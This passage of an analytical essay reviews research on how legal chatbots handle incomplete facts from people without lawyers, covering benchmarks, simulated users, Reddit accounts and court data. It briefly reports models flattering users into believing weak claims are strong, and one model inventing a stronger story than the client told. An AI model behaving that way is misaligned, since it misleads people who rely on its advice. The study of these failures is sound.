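The chatbot may have left out the tenant's deadline because she never said which state she lived in. A benchmark question would normally include the state, so her case casts doubt on the fourth premise, that test questions resemble what people ask.

### What a lawyer adds to a question

A lawyer writing a test question includes the facts that the tenant left out of her one-line message. The tenant could also have written three paragraphs about her landlord's rudeness and mentioned the $700 payment somewhere in the middle.

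Some people can't name their legal problem. *On Wednesdays, We Ask Questions* (Steenhuis and Harvey, 2026) describes a woman who told a newly qualified lawyer that a voodoo doll was harming her. The lawyer kept asking questions and learned that a housemate was threatening her with violence, which was grounds for a restraining order.

Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, argue that finding the relevant facts in such stories is a large part of a lawyer's skill, and that benchmark questions give the model those facts already picked out. If so, a benchmark score is an upper bound on how well the model would serve people without a lawyer. Lawyers have prepared the questions this way in the exam-style benchmarks that Lou and Shin discuss. Their claim that this is true of every legal benchmark they know of is too strong, since LexRubric takes most of its questions from real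 requests for help and PLawBench deliberately leaves facts out.

One paper cites a survey in which US federal judges and court clerks reported that self-represented litigants often omit material information or bury it in a long narrative. It also reports a small experiment on 100 multiple-choice law questions, which added typos to some versions and sentences about beautiful scenery to others. Accuracy generally fell, and the ranking of the three models changed. This is weak evidence about today's chatbots, because the models were small and old and the typos came at least once every four words. But the scenery may have been too easy to ignore, because it looks much less like a relevant fact than, for example, a tenant's complaints about her landlord.

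### What people type

The Frank Bold experiment recorded what people wrote when nobody guided them. The 1,252 users sent 3,847 queries with a median length of 117 characters, about a sentence or two. Some typed a single word, such as "rent" or "divorce", while the longest query had 8,499 characters. Kuk and Harasta report that about 70% of the queries contained no facts about the person's situation.

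Some questions need no facts, such as what an easement is, so the 70% of queries without facts did not necessarily lack something the model needed. In the published counts, people asked for advice in 1,349 queries and gave facts in 1,153, so at least 196 requests for advice came without facts. At least 129 came with facts, which leaves at most 1,220 without. The share of advice requests without facts was therefore between about 15% and 90%, and errors by the model that sorted the queries could widen that range.

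Frank Bold's tool gave one answer to each question and could not ask follow-up questions. Some users tried to make up for this by including everything, and Kuk and Harasta suspect these users feared leaving out something essential.

A pilot study in Zhang, Li and colleagues' *LexPilot* (2026) measured omissions more directly. Sixteen undergraduates, eight of them law students and eight without legal training, each read about 50 real Chinese civil cases for two minutes per case. They wrote to a legal assistant about each case from memory, as if they were the claimant. Legal experts had identified two details in each case on which the outcome depended. The law students included 86.6% of these details. The students without legal training included 68.1%, although their messages were almost as long. At least one of the two details was missing from 44% of their messages (176 of 400), compared with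 21% of the law students' messages (83 of 400).

With only eight people in each group, one or two careless writers could shift these figures noticeably. The task also differed from real life in ways that could push the results in either direction. A person with a real dispute knows it far better than a student who read about it for two minutes, but the students had a court's orderly account of the facts and were not at risk of losing their homes.

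### What models do when facts are missing

LexPilot tested GPT-5.4, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 on the incomplete messages. Only 4% to 7% of their replies explicitly stated that necessary information was missing, while 34% to 41% simply predicted the outcome. In one case, a man wrote that a neighbour had taken 500 bundles of cornstalks from his field after a quarrel over sheep. He mentioned signing a document when the police mediated, but not whether it gave the neighbour the cornstalks. Kimi K2.5's reply stated that he could "absolutely" sue for his loss.

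Another 27% to 35% of the replies gave advice for each possible version of the missing fact. The researchers rank this below admitting that information is missing, but it may serve the person just as well. The tenant would benefit from an answer that told her what to do if the paper came from a court and what to do if it came only from her landlord.

The main benchmark has 432 Chinese civil cases, each with a complete and an incomplete version of the same consultation. Ten models predicted whether the court supported, partly supported or dismissed each claim. The researchers told the models to ask for any missing essential fact, one question at a time, for up to three rounds, and a simulated user replied. The score is a version of kappa in which confusing "supported" with "dismissed" counts four times as much as confusing either with "partly supported".

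| Model | Incomplete facts, no questions | Incomplete facts, questions allowed | Complete facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.431 | 0.518 | 0.646 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.428 | 0.479 | 0.623 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.357 | 0.428 | 0.592 |
| Average of all ten models | 0.350 | 0.390 | 0.510 |

The models regained only about a quarter of the accuracy they had lost to missing facts when they asked questions. They still scored 23.84% lower on average than they did with complete facts, and two of the ten did slightly worse than when they asked nothing.

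Models also ask the wrong questions. In a separate test, the researchers required each model to ask a question and gave it two attempts. Claude Opus 5 did best, but in about a quarter of the cases neither of its questions was both relevant and answerable. The researchers also constructed conversations in which the questions were designed to miss the decisive facts. Claude Opus 5 then scored 0.386, worse than the 0.431 it scored without asking anything. When the questions recovered the missing facts, it scored 0.557. The number of questions a model asks is therefore a poor measure of its skill. In Immigration Bench, too, asking more questions did not improve the guidance.

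A model can predict a verdict correctly and still give bad advice. For example, a tenant with a weak case still has to file on time, but LexPilot would not test whether a model's advice includes this.

### The speeding driver in Singapore

The largest test so far of how models handle missing facts is SG-LegalClarify. The data company Scale AI and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, released it in November 2026. *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark* (Sehwag, 2026) gives the example of a driver who asks what penalty to expect after being caught speeding on an expressway. The answer depends on the type of vehicle, the speed and the number of demerit points the driver already has.

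The penalties in the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Enhanced Penalties for Speeding Offences*, in force since 1 January 2026, show how much difference each fact can make. Drivers who collect 24 demerit points within 24 months have their licences suspended, according to The Straits Times' *More demerit points, higher fines for speeding offences from Jan 1, 2026*.

| Speed over the limit | Vehicle | Points already held | Penalty |
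|---|---|---|---|
| 35 km/h | Light | 0 | S$400 and 12 points |
| 35 km/h | Heavy | 0 | S$500 and 12 points |
| 35 km/h | Light | 12 | S$400, 12 points and a suspended licence |
| 45 km/h | Light | 0 | Prosecution in court and 18 points |

A chatbot that answers at once with "S$400 and 12 points" is right about the first driver and badly wrong about the last two.

The date also matters, although Sehwag doesn't list it. Before 2026, driving 35 km/h over the limit earned eight points. A model that asks all three questions but uses the old table would tell the third driver that the total is now 20 points and the licence is safe. The rules will change again on 1 January 2027, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid Year Road Traffic Situation 2026* (2026).

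Lawyers with expertise in Singapore law wrote 1,100 questions for the benchmark. They left necessary facts out of 760 questions and paired each of those with a complete version, for a total of 1,860 scenarios. In each scenario, a model could question a simulated user before answering. Three AI judges then marked the answers of 19 models against 12,546 criteria. The best model met 69.8% of the mandatory criteria without web search and 77.8% with it.

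Without search, the models asked no questions in about 39% of the incomplete scenarios and asked a needless question in about 28% of the complete ones. On average, they asked about only 39% of the facts the lawyers had identified as missing.

Models often failed to reach the correct conclusion even after asking about every missing fact. In the trials where a model did this and had web search, its conclusion was correct 55.6% of the time and wrong 32.1% of the time. In the other 12.3% it reached no conclusion, which may be harmless if the person then looks for help elsewhere. These trials may have been easier than average, because it is easier to ask about every missing fact when there is only one.

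Sehwag's results suggest that weak knowledge of the law explains some of these failures. Even with search, the models met only 56.5% of the criteria for stating the right legal rule. A developer who trained a model to ask better questions would still have to improve its knowledge of the law.

### Wrong beliefs about the facts

People also get facts wrong. If the tenant writes that her landlord has evicted her and she has to be out by Wednesday, a chatbot might help her find a storage unit, but it should first ask whether a court has ordered her to leave.

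*DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models question what a client tells them. It used 461 Chinese and US court cases, each with two versions of the facts, one as the client believed them and one as the court found them. A simulated client had only the client's version. The model could ask up to ten questions before writing a legal memo, and AI judges compared the memo with both versions.

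The best of the 26 models, GPT-5.5, covered 84% of the facts but met only 58% of the criteria for what it should have asked. In one dispute over performance pay, Claude Opus 4.6 collected 95% of the facts and stated nothing that the conversation didn't support. Its memo still resolved none of the legal issues, because the model accepted the client's theory that the employer had underpaid wages without testing whether the employer had any duty to pay the bonus. The memo would have scored highly on a rubric that covered only whether it reflected the client's story.

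Shi and colleagues reviewed 183 low-scoring consultations in PLawBench and found that the models also often failed to ask for evidence that would corroborate a key fact. In the tenant's case, a model with this weakness would advise her to tell the court about the $700 without asking whether she can prove she paid it.

### What a simulated user can stand for

A simulated user works from a list of facts and instructions about how to reveal them. This lets researchers test every model with the same user, which they could never do with real clients. It is a reasonable way to find out whether a model asks for a particular fact.

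LexPilot checked 288 replies from its simulated user. The simulated user answered 94.4% of direct questions and 91.7% of indirect ones correctly and sufficiently. It rarely revealed a hidden fact when a question only mentioned a legal topic. These results show that it followed its instructions, but real people may behave very differently.

The tenant might hide a fact out of fear, for example if her brother lives with her and isn't on the lease. She might misunderstand a question. If the chatbot asks whether she has been "served", she could say yes because her landlord put a notice on the door, and the chatbot would conclude that a court case had begun. If she has trouble reading, she may not understand a long question. She may also stop replying. A model that asks its most important question last can still score well if the simulated user always stays to answer it.

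DLawBench covers some of this variety. Its simulated clients have the same underlying facts but can be cooperative, dependent, withdrawn or adversarial. Models did worse with dependent clients, who defer to the lawyer, and with withdrawn ones, who volunteer little. Adversarial clients, who challenge the lawyer, caused much less trouble. In one case, a withdrawn client gave evasive answers about a photograph in an online report, and Kimi K2.6 filled the gaps with a stronger story than the client had told. A benchmark with only cooperative clients would miss such failures. Reviewers identified the intended style from conversation extracts 97% of the time, but this only shows that the styles were distinct. DLawBench notes that a real client may be cooperative about the facts and withdrawn about a sensitive detail.

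LexPilot included two kinds of difficult user. One gave a vague first reply, and the other gave incomplete or wrong information and corrected it in the next turn. Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.518 to 0.478 with the first and to 0.450 with the second. Both kinds of user were still far more helpful than some real people, who may never notice their mistakes.

Models probably perform better with simulated users than they would with the public. But real people can also help in ways that simulations leave out. The tenant could upload a photo of her notice, which might give the chatbot her address, the amount and the date without it having to ask. The Vals AI test in which GPT-5 played the person seeking help has the same limits, so its scores are more useful for comparing systems than for predicting how often a tenant would get what she needs.

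### Asking too much or answering too soon

A model that always asks for more facts avoids answering too soon, but it wastes the time of people who have already said enough. *InsufficiencyBench* (2026) tested ten models on 202 items written by practising attorneys, most of them with facts removed, and found that none did well at both asking for missing facts and recognising when they had enough. Models either hedged whether or not facts were missing, or answered using assumptions they had made up. The median recall was 0.44, so a typical model identified fewer than half of the missing facts.

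The benchmark combines the two kinds of error in one score:

F2 = 5PR ÷ (4P + R)

Here P is the share of the facts a model flags that really are missing, and R is the share of the missing facts that it flags. The formula gives R more weight. *Continual Learning of Frontier Models for SovereignAI* (Thomson, 2026), which uses the same measure, gives the example of a question about a goat that has injured two farmhands. The question leaves out the state and who owns the goat. A model that asks only about the state has P = 1 and R = 0.5, so it scores 0.56. A model that asks about both, along with eight things that don't matter, has P = 0.2 and R = 1. It also scores 0.56, although getting ten questions is very different from getting one short question for the person seeking advice. No model in InsufficiencyBench scored above 0.46.

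In LexPilot, Claude Opus 5 recognised 84% of the incomplete consultations but also treated 39% of the complete ones as incomplete. If 44 of every 100 people leave out something essential, as in the pilot study, the model would ask roughly 37 of them for more and answer the other seven too soon. It would also needlessly question about 22 of the 56 people who had said enough. This seems worthwhile if people are willing to answer, since an unnecessary question takes a minute, while a premature answer could lead to someone losing their home. It is less worthwhile if many people give up when asked for more.

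Steenhuis and Harvey warn that confusing or repetitive questions could make people give up before they reach a lawyer. They tested a tool that the Oregon State Bar uses to match people with the right kind of lawyer. Staff complained that an early version used unexplained acronyms and asked for information people had already given. A later version with a stronger model did better. In 200 invented scenarios, each with a hidden fact that should change the type of lawyer, it asked a question that would bring out that fact in 138 (69%). The follow-up corrected 18 wrong classifications and made four correct ones wrong. But in 48 of those 138 scenarios, the tool still didn't choose the expected type of lawyer.

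Despite the average of 69%, in the 20 scenarios about domestic violence the tool only twice asked a question that would reveal the abuse. Someone who writes that she wants to separate from her partner may not mention that he has cut off her access to their bank account, and may not think of it as abuse. Experts recommend asking about violence in every family case, but a benchmark that penalises needless questions would discourage this, because many people don't need to be asked.

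A model can give an answer and ask a question in the same reply. LexPilot's instructions made it do one or the other, but a chatbot could tell the tenant straight away that court deadlines can be very short, explain how to recognise a court paper, and then ask which state she lives in. If she stopped replying then, she would at least know to look for a date. Because she might stop replying, the model should ask about her state and who sent the notice, which affect the deadline, before asking how much rent she owes. She can probably answer those first two questions from the paper in her hand.

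## What people do with the answer and how their cases end

Suppose the tenant answers the chatbot's questions, and it tells her to file a response by Wednesday saying that she paid $700, and to bring the bank record to the hearing. Any competent grader would give this advice full marks, but it helps her only if she understands it, believes it and acts on it. Even then, she may lose her case.

A benchmark score measures none of these four outcomes, and they don't always occur together. She might understand the reply but doubt that a free chatbot could be right about something so serious. She might believe it but be unable to leave work before the court closes on Wednesday. Believing the answer also helps her only if it is right, because a tenant who trusts a wrong date is worse off than one who doubts it and phones the court.

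Researchers could measure all four by giving a chatbot to some people with a legal problem and not to others, then following both groups until their disputes ended. Nobody appears to have published such a trial. JUSTICE plans to interview people from its survey, which may show whether they acted on what chatbots told them, but not how they would have fared without that advice.

In a randomised study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) found that models working alone did better than members of the public using them. Legal problems differ from medical ones, so the gap may not be the same size in law, but a legal benchmark that tests only the model could overstate its value to the public in the same way.

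### Whether people understand the answer

Many people find legal documents hard to follow. *JudgmentLens* (2026) surveyed 34 people without legal training who had been through legal proceedings. Half rated the difficulty of understanding their court judgment at 4 or 5 out of 5, and 29 said the difficulty had left them anxious, helpless or dissatisfied. Thirty-one were willing to try an AI reading tool. One person in the JUSTICE study pasted an email from their own lawyer into a chatbot and asked for it in "normal person language".

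This is evidence that people want explanations, but it doesn't show that they understand the ones they get. *LawCompass* (2026) asked people with and without a legal background to complete three tasks with an AI legal research system, then turned their comments into scores out of five. People without a legal background gave higher scores on all six measures. The gap was widest for trust in the evidence, at 4.5 compared with 3.8. People with a legal background may have noticed faults that the others missed, or they may just be more critical in general.

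Neither score shows that anyone understood the law. The tenant could give a chatbot five out of five for clarity and still text her landlord instead of filing an "answer" with the court. A better test would be to ask her afterwards what she has to do, where and by when.

### Whether people trust it more than a lawyer

People seem slightly more willing to act on AI advice than on a lawyer's when they don't know who wrote it. For *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) wrote 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law, inspired by real questions on Reddit. GPT-4o and UK lawyers answered them. Each participant read nine AI answers and nine lawyers' answers, and rated from 1 to 9 how far they agreed that they would feel confident acting on each.

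| Experiment | Participants | AI advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, source hidden | 50 | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| First, source shown | 50 | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Second, source hidden | 78 | 7.08 | 6.82 |

The preference for AI advice was small and largely disappeared when people knew the source, though the "AI" label didn't put them off. In a third experiment, 110 other people could tell the two kinds of advice apart better than chance, so people were not simply mistaking the AI answers for a lawyer's.

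These ratings concern somebody else's problem, and saying you would act on advice is much easier than taking a morning off work to go to court. The experiments also compared sources of advice rather than correct and incorrect advice, so they can't show whether people trust good answers more than bad ones.

In one question, a council had rejected someone's plan for a metal fence and insisted on plain timber. The lawyer explained that a fence within the height limits needs no planning permission, whatever its material or colour, barring exceptions such as a property in a conservation area. GPT-4o recommended complying with the council. A person who followed that advice might have given up a fence they were entitled to build.

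In other cases the preference for AI looks reasonable. One question came from a tenant whose landlord had agreed to a dog but was now threatening eviction over it. The lawyer discussed deeds of variation and a Supreme Court ruling. GPT-4o explained that the landlord's consent could count if the tenant had evidence of it, and suggested contacting the housing charity Shelter. Many tenants would find GPT-4o's answer easier to use.

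An answer that seems to fit the question well is no more likely to be right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) scored models' answers for relevance and correctness. Every model scored well for relevance (0.73 to 0.82 out of 1), but the correlation between relevance and correctness across individual answers was close to zero (0.08). If the same is true of eviction law, the tenant can't protect herself by choosing the reply that addresses her question most directly.

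### How people check and use the advice

*Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) gives the best recent account of what people do with AI legal answers. It draws on 153 Reddit posts from January 2023 to January 2026 in which people described using AI on their own legal matter. In 77% of the posts, the AI had drafted a document, such as a demand letter or a court filing, so a wrong answer could go straight to an opponent or a judge.

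Only 17.3% of the posts described an independent check against another model, a legal source or a professional. In 30 cases (19.6%), people asked other Reddit users to assess the AI's advice while they could still act differently. Most posts mentioned neither kind of check. Some people may have checked without writing about it, so the share of posters who checked independently could be higher than 17.3%.

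The checks varied in quality. Fifteen posts described comparing several models, and one person made them "argue with each other". Comparing models can expose a mistake that only one of them makes, but it is much less useful when they all lack the same recent rule.

Asking on Reddit has a different weakness, because the replies depend on the forum. About two-thirds of the replies in legal forums discussed the substance of the problem, compared with 11% in forums about AI. Sceptical replies outnumbered supportive ones by 26 to four in legal forums, but supportive replies outnumbered sceptical ones by 579 to 399 in AI forums. Someone who posts a chatbot's draft in an AI forum may therefore become more confident without anyone having checked the law.

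Errors in AI advice can affect people's cases. One person nearly failed to serve legal papers on a defendant after relying on a court address that the AI had made up. But advice can work for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Another person reported that a landlord waived a fee within minutes of receiving a formal letter that cited the law. Such a letter might succeed even if it misstated the law, because the landlord might not notice the error or think the fee worth disputing.

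### Why success stories are not a success rate

Owens and colleagues report that, among posts with a clear result, favourable accounts outnumbered adverse ones by about 20 to 1. Their breakdown by type of opponent implies a lower ratio of roughly 11 to 1, with about 53 favourable accounts and five adverse ones. Both ratios are high, but neither measures how well chatbots work.

But it measures what people chose to post. Suppose that chatbots leave 500 people better off and 500 worse off. If 100 people from the first group and five from the second write about it, Reddit will have 20 success stories for every failure. People who lost may not post because they are embarrassed or never find out that the chatbot's advice was the reason. Owens and colleagues also could not rule out that some posts were disguised advertising. Even an honest and complete set of stories would not show how many of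 the same people would have won without AI.

The results also varied with the opponent:

| Opponent | Posts | Favourable | Adverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person without a lawyer | 18 | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Company or institution | 68 | 45.6% | 2.9% |
| The state | 16 | 31.3% | 6.3% |
| Person with a lawyer | 31 | 25.8% | 6.5% |

AI-written letters plausibly work less well on an opponent whose lawyer can recognise a weak argument. However, the fall from 50.0% (nine of 18 posts) to 25.8% (eight of 31) could be partly chance because the samples are small. Disputes involving lawyers may also take longer, so people may have posted before they knew the result. The table is a reason to test chatbots against opponents who have lawyers, but it doesn't show how much a tenant's chances fall when her landlord hires one.

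### More people in court without a lawyer

Court records don't depend on who chooses to post, and they show a sharp rise in self-representation. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) examines US federal civil cases. (All three work for micro1, a company that makes legal AI benchmarks.) The share of non-prisoner cases with a self-represented litigant stayed between 9.5% and 12.1% from 2005 to 2022, then reached 14.5% in the 2024 fiscal year and 16.8% in 2025.

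To rule out some explanations, the researchers compared these cases with petitions from prisoners in the same 89 court districts:

relative increase = change in non-prisoner cases − change in prisoner petitions

From 2022 to 2025, self-representation in non-prisoner cases rose by 6.6 percentage points relative to prisoner petitions. The gap between the two groups had already been narrowing slowly before 2022, and adjusting for that trend reduces the increase to 5.7 points.

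The subtraction removes the effect of anything that changed both groups equally, such as a new filing fee or a different way of recording cases. It can't separate the effect of chatbots from that of other changes that mainly affected people outside prison. Prisoners are also an awkward comparison group because they already represented themselves in more than 90% of their petitions, so the share had little room to rise. The share fell slightly, which accounts for part of the 6.6 points.

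Shah and Levy (2026) had found the same rise a few months earlier in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* and argued that it was hard to explain without AI. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* offers two other explanations. Households had fallen further into debt, and in 2025 the federal government cut back its enforcement of consumer protection and civil rights law, which left people to bring their own cases.

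The timing fits both AI and the enforcement cuts as explanations. Zhang and colleagues put the relative increase at 0.3 points in 2023, 1.5 in 2024 and 6.6 in 2025. ChatGPT's use grew quickly over those years, but the largest jump also came in the year of the cuts. Civil rights cases fit both explanations too. The share of civil rights plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from an average of 26% in 2010–2022 to 38% in 2025. These plaintiffs often have to write a detailed complaint, which AI makes easier, but they may also have lost the most from weaker enforcement.

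Debt is a less convincing explanation. Georgetown Law cites a rise in self-representation from 10% to 14% between 2008 and 2012, but the share in Zhang and colleagues' main series never went above 12.1% in those years. They also found no recent rise in California's small claims courts, where people fill in a one-page form and lawyers may not appear. This is consistent with AI mattering mostly because it makes long documents easier to write. Chatbots probably caused some of the federal increase, but the comparison with prisoners can't show how much.

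The increase also came from people who chose to sue in federal court. Shah and Levy found that the number of cases a year with a self-represented plaintiff roughly doubled, from an average of 19,705 in 2015–2022 to 39,167 in 2025, while the number with a self-represented defendant fell slightly. The tenant, by contrast, would be a defendant, almost certainly in a state court, and she can't avoid the case by deciding not to file.

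### How AI-assisted complaints fare

In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) examined what happens after such plaintiffs file. ("Pro se" is the American legal term for acting without a lawyer.) Cohen-Sasson collected 12,842 complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit, from self-represented plaintiffs in civil rights cases and cases under various other federal statutes. The main comparison covers complaints that people wrote after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, excluding those on a court's standard form.

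Nobody recorded which plaintiffs had used AI, so Cohen-Sasson looked for three traits common in AI writing: sentences of similar length, words that models overuse, and a varied vocabulary. The study flagged complaints whose average rank on the three traits was above the 75th percentile. Some complaints from before ChatGPT's release were also flagged, but the flagged share of freely written complaints was 13.9 percentage points higher after the release.

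The flagged share rose almost in step with ChatGPT's user numbers, but any two things that grow steadily will appear closely related. More persuasive evidence is that the share of complaints scoring high on all three traits rose from 2.1% to 8.3%, more than the growth of each trait separately would explain.

Courts dismissed the flagged complaints more often:

| Result | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
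| Dismissed, of closed cases | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Ended before the defendant answered, of closed cases | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Plaintiff won, of cases with a clear judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The difference in dismissals is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference in wins easily could be. The win rates come from about three wins in 47 judgments and 28 in 333, which is too little evidence to show either that AI hurt plaintiffs' chances of winning or that it made no difference. They also leave out settlements, in which a plaintiff may get much of what they wanted. Many of the most recent cases were still open, and cases that end quickly tend to end in dismissal.

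#### Errors in the flag

Suppose that a fifth of the flagged complaints involved no AI and a fifth of the unflagged ones did. If a and b are the true dismissal rates with and without AI, and the errors had nothing to do with the strength of the case, then:

0.8a + 0.2b = 61.1
0.2a + 0.8b = 53.6

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.6(a − b) = 7.5, so the true gap would be 12.5 points. Random errors therefore make the gap look smaller than it is. Errors that depend on the kind of plaintiff could make it look larger. For example, people who copy polished passages from old lawsuits might be wrongly flagged as using AI, and might also bring weaker cases.

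Georgetown Law raises a similar objection to the commercial AI detector that Shah and Levy used, citing research in which detectors wrongly flagged writing by non-native English speakers. But in a sample that included complaints by lawyers, the detector flagged only one of 800 federal complaints from 2019–2022, compared with 18% of those from early 2026. False alarms can't explain much of that rise, but the detector may have missed AI-drafted complaints that people rewrote in their own words.

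#### Weaker cases

AI could also raise the dismissal rate without harming any case, by making weak cases easier to file. Suppose courts would dismiss 540 of 1,000 complaints written without AI. AI improves those complaints, so courts dismiss only 500 of them, but it also prompts 300 more people to sue, and courts dismiss 270 of the new complaints. The dismissal rate rises from 54% to 59% (770 of 1,300), even though 40 more of the original complaints and 30 of the new ones avoid dismissal.

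If many weak cases had entered the courts, overall results for self-represented litigants should have worsened. Shah and Levy found little sign of this among cases that closed within 180 days. Dismissals rose from about 60% to 63% and settlements from 20% to 23%, while losses fell from 19% to 13% and wins stayed below 1%. Dismissals and losses together fell from 79% to 76%, which Georgetown Law could fairly cite as a slight improvement.

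The two studies are compatible, because AI-assisted cases could be weaker without noticeably changing the overall dismissal rate. If 14% of complaints involved AI and courts dismissed those 7.5 percentage points more often, the overall rate would rise by only about one point (0.14 × 7.5), which would be hard to see among the other changes.

#### Formal writing and encouragement

Cohen-Sasson also suggests that AI may be better at making a complaint look legal than at setting out the facts that make a claim plausible, which federal courts look for at this stage. The typical flagged complaint had 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4 for the others. A rubric that gave points for citations would have favoured the flagged complaints, which judges dismissed more often.

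Models also tend to agree with their users, so they may persuade someone that a weak claim is strong. In one of the conversations that JUSTICE collected, a person described a possible medical negligence claim and asked whether the chatbot agreed with their view. Cohen-Sasson's data don't include what the chatbots told people, so they can't separate this effect from the others.

Whether a dismissal leaves someone worse off depends on which explanation applies, and the 61.1% figure doesn't separate them. Someone who filed a hopeless lawsuit because of a chatbot's advice may have lost months and the $405 federal filing fee, while someone who had a reasonable claim but could never have written a complaint alone at least got that claim before a judge.

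## Comparing AI with lawyers, pass marks and no help at all

Whether it is acceptable for a chatbot to give one tenant in fifty the wrong deadline depends on what it is compared with. Researchers can use a fixed pass mark, a lawyer baseline (the score lawyers get on the same questions under the same marking), or what the person would have done without the chatbot. The same chatbot can fail the first comparison and pass the other two. With 98% of deadlines right, it fails a pass mark of 99%, but it does better than lawyers who get 97% right and far better than tenants would do by guessing, if half of them would guess wrong.

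### The Access to Justice Benchmark

The pass mark closest to the tenant's situation comes from the Access to Justice Benchmark, the test by Vals AI and NextLadder Ventures in which GPT-5 played the person seeking help. EconoTimes reports that the two organisations worked with legal aid experts on 504 scenarios about state law in California, Louisiana, Maryland, New York, Texas and Virginia. The November 2026 results cover 252 of them, and Vals AI is keeping the rest for private validation. The systems could search the web and ask follow-up questions. An AI judge, Decider v1.2, marked the conversations.

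Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max came first with 76.37%, followed by Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 74.94% and Wonder Full with 74.68%. Vals AI says the gaps between these three are within the margin of error. All 23 systems scored below its 80% pass mark.

Bad luck with the scenarios can't explain why the best system fell short of the pass mark. Vals AI's results page for the model, *Qwen 3.8 Max*, gives a margin of ±0.68 points. This appears to be a standard error, which would put the pass mark more than five standard errors above the model's score.

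The margin also gives a rough estimate of how much scores varied between conversations. If it reflects differences between the 252 scenarios, their scores had a standard deviation of about 11 points (0.68 × √252). If the scores also followed a bell curve, about 37% of Qwen 3.8 Max's conversations would have reached 80%, even though its average did not. Under the same assumptions, a model that averaged exactly 80% would pass the test but fall short in about half its conversations.

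The systems' main weakness was local help, where they met 30% to 50% of the criteria, compared with 78% to 87% for explaining legal concepts. Many pointed to a national directory instead of naming a specific service, and 21 of the 23 systems included such directories in at least 70% of their final responses. Vals AI's experts warned that a directory may leave people to work out which listed programme serves their area. The tenant has only until Wednesday to do that and get an appointment.

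### What could justify 80%

EconoTimes does not explain why the pass mark is 80%, and Vals AI and NextLadder Ventures are still preparing a fuller report. According to Sacra's company profile *Vals AI*, NextLadder Ventures also invested in Vals AI as part of a $40 million funding round that closed in August 2026. Nothing suggests that this influenced the pass mark, but it is a reason to want a published explanation.

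A pass mark for an average score means little unless readers know the mix of criteria, because a model could pass or fail depending on that mix while giving the tenant the same answer. A model at the top of both ranges would score 87% for explanations and 50% for local services. If a tenth of the criteria concerned local services and the rest concerned explanations, the model would average 83% and pass. If three-tenths concerned local services, it would average 76% and fail.

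Exam boards have a standard way to justify a pass mark, called the Angoff method. Experts imagine a candidate who is only just competent, estimate their chance of getting each item right, and add up the chances. For the tenant's ten-point rubric, a housing lawyer might decide that a barely acceptable answer would certainly state the deadline and explain how to file, probably mention the bank record, and have a 10% chance of citing the statute. If the ten chances add up to 6.6, the pass mark is 66%.

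That number is at least based on an argument, with estimates that other lawyers could dispute. But it still wouldn't protect the tenant, because Answer B, which left out the deadline, met nine of the ten criteria and would pass at 66% or 80%. Even with a pass mark for the total, the deadline needs to be a mandatory criterion.

Another way to test a pass mark is to check whether lawyers reach it. Lawyers scored 69% on an earlier Vals AI test, so they would have failed with a pass mark of 80%.

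### Lawyers and AI on legal research

That test was the October 2025 legal research study in which Vals AI put 200 questions about US law to four AI products and to lawyers from one US firm. The lawyers scored 69%, and the products (Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT) scored between 74% and 78%. Lawyers and law librarians marked the answers without knowing who or what had written them. The AI answers are from July 2025, so the scores are out of date, but how the gap arose is still relevant to newer comparisons.

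The lawyers wrote shorter answers, which Vals AI suggests may have omitted parts of the reference answers that large law firms had supplied. The lawyers also had fewer scores of zero, so they were often correct but earned only partial credit. An average doesn't show this difference. A source that scores 80% on 95 questions and zero on five averages 76%, more than a source that scores 69% every time. The tenant might sensibly choose the second, depending on what kind of failures the zeros were. Seven of the AI failures were technical faults that produced no response, so they could not have misled anyone.

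Vals AI also reports that the AI products did better than the lawyers on 150 of the questions, by an average of 31 points, and that where the lawyers did better, their average margin was nine points. These margins imply an AI lead of about 21 points (0.75 × 31 − 0.25 × 9), but the lead in the published overall scores is between five and nine. The margins may describe a different set of comparisons, so the overall scores are the safer guide.

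The choice of products may also have favoured AI. Vals AI let companies withdraw before publication, which gave those expecting a poor result a reason to stay out. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that all the market leaders were missing. But ChatGPT, the most relevant of the four products for the public, was as accurate as the specialist products (80%).

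### Professors who preferred AI answers

In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Nyarko, Salinas and colleagues, 2026), 16 US professors of contract law wrote 40 questions of the kind that students ask after class. The professors wrote answers, then judged 2,918 anonymous pairs, each with one human answer and one AI answer. They preferred the AI answer 75.33% of the time. They flagged 3.53% of the AI answers as harmful, compared with 12.06% of their peers' answers.

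Wally Boston's *The Uncomfortable Lesson of “Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers”* reports that the AI answers came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which won 75.92% of its comparisons, and from NotebookLM, a Google tool that could consult the course's casebook and won 74.75%. All the professors preferred the AI answers overall, though one chose them only 56% of the time. The advantage held for questions that called for judgement as well as for recall. On hypothetical cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro won 74.24% of its comparisons.

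Length is a less likely explanation here than in JudgmentBench, where the better responses were nearly always longer. Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study* explains that the researchers matched the AI answers to the human ones in length and structure. They also measured features such as clarity and confidence of tone, which accounted for only part of the AI advantage.

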